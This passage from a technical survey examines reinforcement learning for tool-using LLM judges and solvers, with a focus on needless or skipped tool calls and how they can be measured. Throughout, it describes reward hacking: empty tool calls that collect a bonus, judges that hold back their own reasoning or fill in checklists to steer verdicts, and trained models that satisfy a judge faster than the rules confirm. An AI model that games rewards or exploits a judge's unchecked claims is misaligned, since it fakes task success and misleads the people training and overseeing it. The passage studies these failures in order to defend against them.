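| Judge choosing between two answers | 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
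| Solver with four options | 25% | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Judge ranking four answers | 4.2% | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.021 |
| Solver with an open question | 1% | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

The judge given two answers gains 50 times as much as the solver given an open question. Multiple-choice solvers fall in between. This fits with what *CodeV* (2025) reports, that models often guess from the answer options while using their tools unfaithfully.

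GRPO widens the gap between open questions and questions with two possible answers. If eight rollouts all guess on an open question, about 92 percent of groups contain no correct answer, and a gated bonus has no effect in those groups. With two possible answers, fewer than 1 percent of groups are entirely wrong, so the bonus influences training almost every time.

The bonus meant to encourage practice can instead favor empty calls while a model is still learning to use a tool. In the earlier example of a judge that still searches badly, a real search has an expected reward of 0.83 with the bonus, while an empty one has 0.90 because it earns the bonus without confusing the judge. This problem doesn't arise for a solver that succeeds 1 percent of the time without a tool and 5 percent with a clumsy call, since a real call has an expected reward of 0.075 and an empty one 0.015.

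Once the judge can use its tool well, a real letter count has an expected reward of 1.43, compared with 0.90 for an empty call. Training then favors real counts, as long as some rollouts still contain them.

### Defenses and their loopholes

Giving the tool bonus only when the final answer is correct is easy to implement, but it doesn't encourage tool use on questions that the model always gets wrong. In *FaithEyes* (2026), a visual solver trained with this kind of gated reward increasingly wrote broken code, and its number of tool calls fell sharply toward zero. The developers instead rewarded the share of calls that were helpful, whether or not the final answer was correct. A solver could earn the full reward with one easy, helpful call, and it would learn to exploit any errors in how calls are judged helpful.

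A stronger defense requires the verdict to depend on the tool's result. *AgentTune* (2026), a system for training tool-using models, includes a crude version that caps an answer's score at 0.2 if the answer shares no words with the retrieved text, but a model could avoid the cap by copying one word. A stricter test replaces the result and measures how far the judge's confidence in the correct verdict falls. If confidence is 0.95 with the real letter count and 0.55 with an unrelated number, the result gets a credit of 0.40. A result the judge ignores gets no credit. Each replacement requires processing part of the rollout again, though Ma, Huang and colleagues reduce this work by storing the computation for the text before the result.

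Rewarding a judge just because its verdict depends on a tool result would encourage useless calls. The judge could look up a random word and choose answer A whenever the result is long. Its verdict would then depend entirely on the tool but be no better than a guess. Rewarding only changes toward the correct verdict fixes this on average, but the judge could still hold back its own reasoning to make the result appear to matter more.

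Developers can also let a program compute the verdict from the judge's findings. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) studied models that fill in intermediate findings, such as a checklist, before giving an answer. In fact-checking, the gap between one model's findings and its answers was as large as 0.63. When a tool performed the last step, the gap fell to 0.03 or less for every model tested. The study attributes much of the original gap to difficulty in applying the rule rather than to ignoring the findings. This method works only if a fixed rule connects the findings to the verdict, and even then a judge could fill in the checklist to produce a particular verdict.

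Altering the evidence during training lowers the reward for models that ignore it. Zhao and colleagues hid the relevant part of some images and rewarded the solver for saying that it couldn't answer. They made similar edits to irrelevant parts of other images, so the solver couldn't treat editing marks as a sign that a question was unanswerable. The unanswerable questions made up 7.5 percent of the 13,000 used in reinforcement learning. Leaving them out lowered accuracy on HaloQuest, a test of false claims about images, from 70.7 to 31.7 percent.

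To discourage a judge from ignoring a document when it chooses between two answers, a developer could prepare two copies of the document that support opposite verdicts, and reward the judge only if it gets both right. For example, one copy could give a mailing address in Carson City and the other an address in Las Vegas. A judge that ignores the document and always prefers the same answer gets only one verdict right, so it earns nothing. Random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. The developer would have to write consistent edits and run twice as many rollouts, and a judge might learn to spot the edited copy. The method doesn't transfer easily to running code, because the answers themselves determine the output of, for example, a program that counts their letters.

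Scoring both answer orders is simpler. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) notes that swapping the candidates can reverse a judge's comparison. If the reward requires a correct verdict in both orders, a judge that always picks the first answer earns nothing, and the gain from an empty call followed by random guesses falls from 0.25 to 0.125. But a judge that always prefers the longer answer gives the same verdict in both orders, so it still gains 0.25 if it is right on half the pairs. This defense also doubles the number of rollouts, and its effect on superficial calls is untested.

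Finally, developers can drop the bonus after an early stage, as *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* does but *ARM-Thinker* does not. Without the bonus, a real letter count has an expected reward of 0.95 and an empty call 0.60, so training again favors the real count. Dropping the bonus is too late if empty calls have already replaced all the real ones, as in *DeepEyesV2*, because GRPO then has no real calls to compare them with. On the consoling messages, an empty call and no call both receive 0.75, so empty calls can persist there. A small penalty per call would discourage them but might also suppress useful checks.

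## How needless calls and skipped checks are measured in judges

Replacing a tool's result can show whether a judge relied on it, but not whether the judge needed that call or should have made one it skipped. Most papers report the number of calls and the overall accuracy, but these can't identify needless or wrongly skipped calls either.

If a penalty on each tool call halves a judge's calls without changing its accuracy, the judge may have dropped only needless calls. Or it may have dropped useful ones while getting better at judging from the text alone, in which case restoring those calls would make it more accurate.

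### Running the same judge with and without tools

In a matched test, one judge evaluates the same pairs twice, once with tools and once without. Each pair falls into one of four groups, depending on whether each verdict was right. The table shows how 100 pairs fall into these groups for two invented judges that are equally accurate with tools and make 40 calls each. The numbers in parentheses are the pairs on which the judge called a tool in the run with tools.

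| Verdict without tools → with tools | Judge 1: pairs (with a call) | Judge 2: pairs (with a call) |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 72 (28) | 60 (4) |
| Wrong → right | 8 (8) | 20 (20) |
| Right → wrong | 2 (2) | 2 (2) |
| Wrong → wrong | 18 (2) | 18 (14) |
| Correct with tools | 80 | 80 |
| Needless calls | 32 | 20 |
| Skipped checks | 12 | 1 |

For now, assume that each judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair under the same conditions. Only the calls that turned a wrong verdict into a right one were useful, which leaves 32 needless calls for Judge 1 and 20 for Judge 2. Without making a call, Judge 1 got 16 pairs wrong and Judge 2 got 4 wrong. The skipped checks are the pairs in this group that a call would have corrected, so the developer finds them with a third run that forces a call. In this example, the forced call corrects 12 of Judge 1's 16 wrong verdicts and 1 of Judge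 2's 4.

If Judge 1 called its tool exactly when needed, it would be right on 94 pairs with only 20 calls. Judge 2 would be right on only 83, so a better reward for calls would help it much less.

Real judges are less consistent, so comparing one run with the tool to one run without it can misclassify individual calls. On the letter count, the judge was right 60 percent of the time without the tool and 95 percent with it. If the two runs are independent, both are right in 57 of 100 pairs, so 57 useful calls look needless. On the consoling messages, where the call makes no difference, the judge still goes from wrong without the tool to right with it in about 19 of 100 pairs, and from right to wrong in about 19 others.

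Subtracting the number of verdicts that got worse from the number that got better removes this error on average. This gives 38 − 3 = 35 for the letter counts and 0 for the messages, which matches the value of the call in both cases. The test can therefore measure the value of calls across many pairs, but classifying a single call requires repeated runs.

Labeling the prompts in advance takes less work. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a test of solvers, marks some prompts as requiring a tool because only the tool can supply the answer, such as a real-time price. It also labels answers that don't reflect what a correct call returned. Advance labels can reveal skipped checks, unlike the ratings of individual calls in *PRIOR*. They work less well for letter counts, because judges differ in whether they need code to count letters.

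### Gains and harms in visual solvers

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* applied the matched test at 21 points during the training of two solvers that could crop an image and zoom in on it. Qwen3-VL-8B had already been trained with this tool, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B had no explicit training with it. Both learned from about 15,000 questions with GRPO and an outcome-only reward, and the study tested them on six sets of questions about visual details.

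The study splits the difference between accuracy with and without tools into four parts:

difference = fixed with a call + fixed without a call − spoiled with a call − spoiled without a call

"Fixed" means the answer was wrong without tools and right with them, and "spoiled" means the reverse. The parts without a call are needed because a tool's description in the prompt can change an answer even if the solver never calls the tool. When solvers saw the description but could not call the tool, accuracy fell by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 points for Qwen3-VL. A "tools off" run therefore needs to remove the description too, or the untrained Qwen3-VL would appear to gain 21 points from its tool instead of 8.

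Each part is also a product of three numbers. For answers fixed with a call, these are the share of questions that the solver fails without tools, how often it calls the tool on them, and how often those calls succeed. In the invented example, Judge 1 called its tool on 10 of the 26 pairs it got wrong without tools, and fixed 8 of them. Judge 2 called its tool on 34 of 38 and fixed 20. Judge 1 therefore uses its tool well but often fails to call it, while Judge 2 usually calls its tool but uses it less well.

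The table shows what changed during training, in percent.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL, before | Qwen2.5-VL, after | Qwen3-VL, before | Qwen3-VL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 48.4 | 63.4 | 53.0 | 69.3 |
| Accuracy with the tool | 41.9 | 65.4 | 61.2 | 74.2 |
| Failed without the tool: share right after a call | 9.7 | 13.2 | 41.1 | 36.6 |
| Solved without the tool: share wrong after a call | 39.8 | 4.4 | 15.7 | 6.8 |

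After training, both solvers were much more accurate even without the tool. For Qwen3-VL, the tool's benefit shrank from about 8 points to 5, although accuracy with the tool rose by 13. A developer who looked only at accuracy with the tool might have attributed that gain to better tool use. Calls also spoiled far fewer answers. How often calls fixed an answer changed little, and the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap.

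The success rate of tool calls is hard to interpret, because the questions a solver fails without tools become fewer and harder as it improves. By the end of training, calls succeeded substantially more often on the questions that Qwen2.5-VL or Qwen3-VL had failed at the start, but there was little improvement on those the solver still couldn't answer without the tool.

To look for skipped checks, the study took questions from three of the tests, using only those that Qwen2.5-VL failed without the tool both before and after training. When the model had the tool, it still failed 370 of these questions, including 271 where it made no call. Two authors reviewed 100 of the 271 and decided that the model should have called the tool in 82.

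Scaled up, that would be about 220 missed calls, but many of them might not have helped. The solver made a call and still failed on 99 questions. It cropped the wrong area in 52 of these and misread a good crop in 37. When it made calls on questions it had failed without the tool, it succeeded about 13 percent of the time. At that rate, the missed calls would have fixed only about 30 answers.

Some of the fixed answers don't reflect good tool use either. Two doctoral students and another language model reviewed the answers that each trained solver fixed when it called the tool. They agreed that the crop had helped in 93 percent of cases for Qwen3-VL, but in only 63 percent for Qwen2.5-VL.

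The study also compared three ways of training. Removing the tool during training made little difference to final accuracy when the tool was unavailable in testing. Qwen2.5-VL trained this way scored 64.4 percent, compared with 63.6 percent after training with the tool. But it almost never called the tool when it later had access, so its calls spoiled or fixed almost no answers.

When trained with the tool and an outcome-only reward, Qwen2.5-VL still used the tool to fix some wrong answers, and its calls spoiled fewer correct ones. When training added a 0.1 bonus for correct answers that used the tool, the model made more calls, which fixed more answers but also spoiled more. The success rate of its calls on questions it failed without the tool rose only modestly. Qwen3-VL, which was already familiar with the tool, performed similarly under all three training methods. The effect of a bonus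 seems to depend on how familiar the model is with its tool, although two solvers with one tool are weak evidence for a general rule.

Much larger solvers can also lose correct answers when given tools. *ReVision* (2026) ran Qwen3.5-397B-A17B with and without tools on 11,572 questions about images. Tools raised its accuracy on all six test sets but turned some correct answers into wrong ones. In one example, retrieved evidence displaced a correct answer based on the image.

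### What judges themselves show

No experiment covered here includes the full matched test of a judge trained with reinforcement learning to use tools. Xu and colleagues came closest by prompting Qwen3-8B, without further training, to judge the same pairs with and without a Python interpreter. The last column shows one of the 8-billion-parameter versions of TIR-Judge, which they trained from Qwen3-8B. All figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

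| Pairs | Qwen3-8B, no tool | Qwen3-8B, interpreter | TIR-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 80.2 | 85.2 | 94.0 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 58.4 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| IFBench (mixed instructions) | 61.3 | 52.5 | 68.9 |
| CodeJudgeBench (programs) | 60.8 | 54.9 | 69.3 |
| PPE (average of five sets, including MATH and IFEval) | 65.5 | 65.7 | 75.7 |

The PPE average rose by only 0.2 points because losses elsewhere offset most of a 5-point gain on mathematics. The untrained judge did worse at comparing programs when it could run them, which fits the view of Xu and colleagues that the model can't write reliable code before training. The drop was larger when the judge scored each answer separately, and its accuracy on IFBench fell from 55.9 to 27.1 percent. Guessing would do better, so many of these failures may be tied or missing scores instead of wrong preferences.

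Xu and colleagues also compared TIR-Judge with the text-only judge they had trained on the same data. TIR-Judge was consistently more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, but did slightly worse on chat and safety.

Needless calls may not explain this loss, because TIR-Judge's reward already forbade calls on prompts about safety and general helpfulness. The paper also includes a judging prompt about harmlessness that doesn't mention tools. If the safety pairs used that prompt, the judge may have made no calls there. The loss could instead come from learning two ways of judging at once, or from variation between training runs. Running the trained TIR-Judge with its interpreter switched off would distinguish between these explanations.

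*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that assesses whether a computer-use agent, a model that operates software by clicking and typing, completed its task. The judge first turns the agent's recorded session into a text timeline. It can then query individual screenshots for up to 8 rounds before giving a verdict. The researchers trained their 9-billion-parameter version to imitate larger models, so training did not directly reward or penalize its calls.

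Wan and colleagues sorted the sessions by length into five equal-sized groups. The number of questions grew slowly with length. In the longest group, the judge averaged more than 8 calls because one round can include several questions, so a cap on rounds does not strictly limit the number of calls. They present this growth as the judge adapting its compute to the case. Longer sessions contain more places where a detail could matter, but a judge that asked needless questions in proportion to length would produce the same pattern.

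An ablation gives better evidence that the questions helped. It removed the question rounds from the same system, using two larger models, and judged the same 278 sessions. With the questions, the F1 score for the overall verdict, which balances false alarms against misses, rose from 72.6 to 74.9, and the score for finding the agent's individual mistakes rose from 38.7 to 45.7. The questions helped more with locating errors than with deciding the outcome, so a developer who measured only the final verdict would have undervalued them. These are net effects, so they don't show how many correct verdicts the questions made wrong.

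Another of their experiments suggests that extra evidence can make a judge less accurate. For each of 123 sessions that a single screenshot could decide, they gave another judge, CUAJudge, that screenshot and a growing number of others from the same session. Its F1 score fell from 68 to 61, mainly because it accepted more failed sessions. Adding the same amount of meaningless image noise didn't lower the score. A needless call that returns plausible but irrelevant material may therefore reduce accuracy as well as waste time, although in this experiment the researchers supplied the extra screenshots, rather than the judge's own calls.

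### Labels that reward agreement instead of truth

Solvers usually train on questions with a reference answer, while many judges train on annotators' preferences. To measure how far these preferences can differ from the truth, Findeis and colleagues asked three people to compare the same pairs of long factual answers that they had given their judges. When the annotators chose a winner, they agreed with the correct label only 76.83 percent of the time. They declared a tie on 18 percent of pairs.

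Random errors in the labels only shrink the apparent value of a tool call, but systematic errors can make a useful call look harmful. Suppose annotators choose the more accurate answer on 77 percent of pairs and the more confident but less accurate one on the rest. A judge that has learned to predict their choices perfectly agrees with every label without making a call. A fact check would raise its accuracy from 77 to 100 percent but lower its agreement with the labels from 100 to 77 percent. Training on these labels would discourage the check, and the check would appear harmful in a matched test that used the same labels.

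Rule-based labels can also be wrong. Wan and colleagues ran a judge built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, over about 1,000 recorded sessions that already had such labels, and it disagreed with the labels on 71. A human reviewer who did not know which verdict was the judge's agreed with the judge on 48 of these, so about two thirds of its apparent errors were probably errors in the labels.

These experiments show that the labels are unreliable, but they didn't involve training a judge on faulty labels and counting its calls. The claim that such labels teach judges to skip checks is still supported only by argument.

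### Checks on only one answer

A judge comparing two answers can also check only one of them, a problem that a solver working on a single question doesn't have. Suppose one biography contains one wrong date and another contains three. A judge that checks only the first finds the error and chooses the second. The call was relevant and its result was correct, but it led to the wrong verdict. Process-level credit based on the judge's confidence would penalize this call, even though it would have been useful if the judge had also checked the second biography.

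When a tool seems useful for only one of the two answers, the system of Findeis and colleagues chooses at random, with equal odds, between its tool-based procedure and the ordinary judge. Their accuracy figures combine these pairs with the others, so they don't show whether checking only one answer did harm.

Test data can hide the harm of skipping a check. The researchers planted errors in only one answer of each factual pair, so finding an error usually identifies the worse answer. Checking the second answer would look needless on such pairs, though it could decide the verdict when both answers contain mistakes. This is also an inference, which a developer could test by forcing the judge to check one answer, the other, or both.

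### When another model trains against the judge

A skipped check may lead a solver to one wrong answer, but in a judge used as a reward model it can leave a gap that the model in training learns to exploit.

*Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge of chess commentary that splits each commentary into separate claims and checks them with a chess engine and other tools. Claims that the tools can't verify, such as purely strategic ones, don't count toward the factual score, so a model trained to maximize that score could replace checkable statements with vague remarks about strategy. A second score, for how many of an expert's points the commentary covers, would partly offset this. These are predictions, because Hebbar and colleagues used the scores to compare models, not to train them.

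There is direct evidence that training can exploit a judge more generally. Wan and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to operate software, using three judges as the reward. They also scored every training session with the test environment's rules. The table shows the average rise in pass rates across three kinds of software, in percentage points, over 75 training steps.

| Judge used as the reward | Rise according to the judge | Rise according to the rules | Unconfirmed rise |
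|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

Most of the apparent improvement from training with CUAJudge was not confirmed by the rules. On held-out tasks, the resulting model succeeded 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 31.6 percent for the model trained with SeekJudge. But a small gap between a judge's scores and the rules' scores doesn't guarantee a good reward. OS-Themis was stricter than the rules throughout, and the model trained with it succeeded only 25.6 percent of the time.

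Some of the unconfirmed rise may be real, since the rules also make mistakes. The experiment shows that a model can learn to satisfy a judge faster than it improves at the task, but not that the model does so by finding claims the judge doesn't check. It didn't trace the gap to particular checks the judges skipped, and the three judges differ in much more than their tool calls.

If models do find such claims, a call can become more valuable after the judge has learned to skip it. Suppose the judge accepts every claim it doesn't check, and one kind of claim is false in 4 percent of answers. A reliable check raises accuracy by 0.04, so a per-call penalty of 0.05 teaches the judge to skip it. A model trained against this judge then loses no reward by making false claims of that kind. If they spread to 40 percent of its answers, the check would raise accuracy by 0.40, but the judge is no longer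 being trained. A matched test on the original answers would still give 0.04. The developer would have to repeat the test on new answers from the model in training to detect the change.
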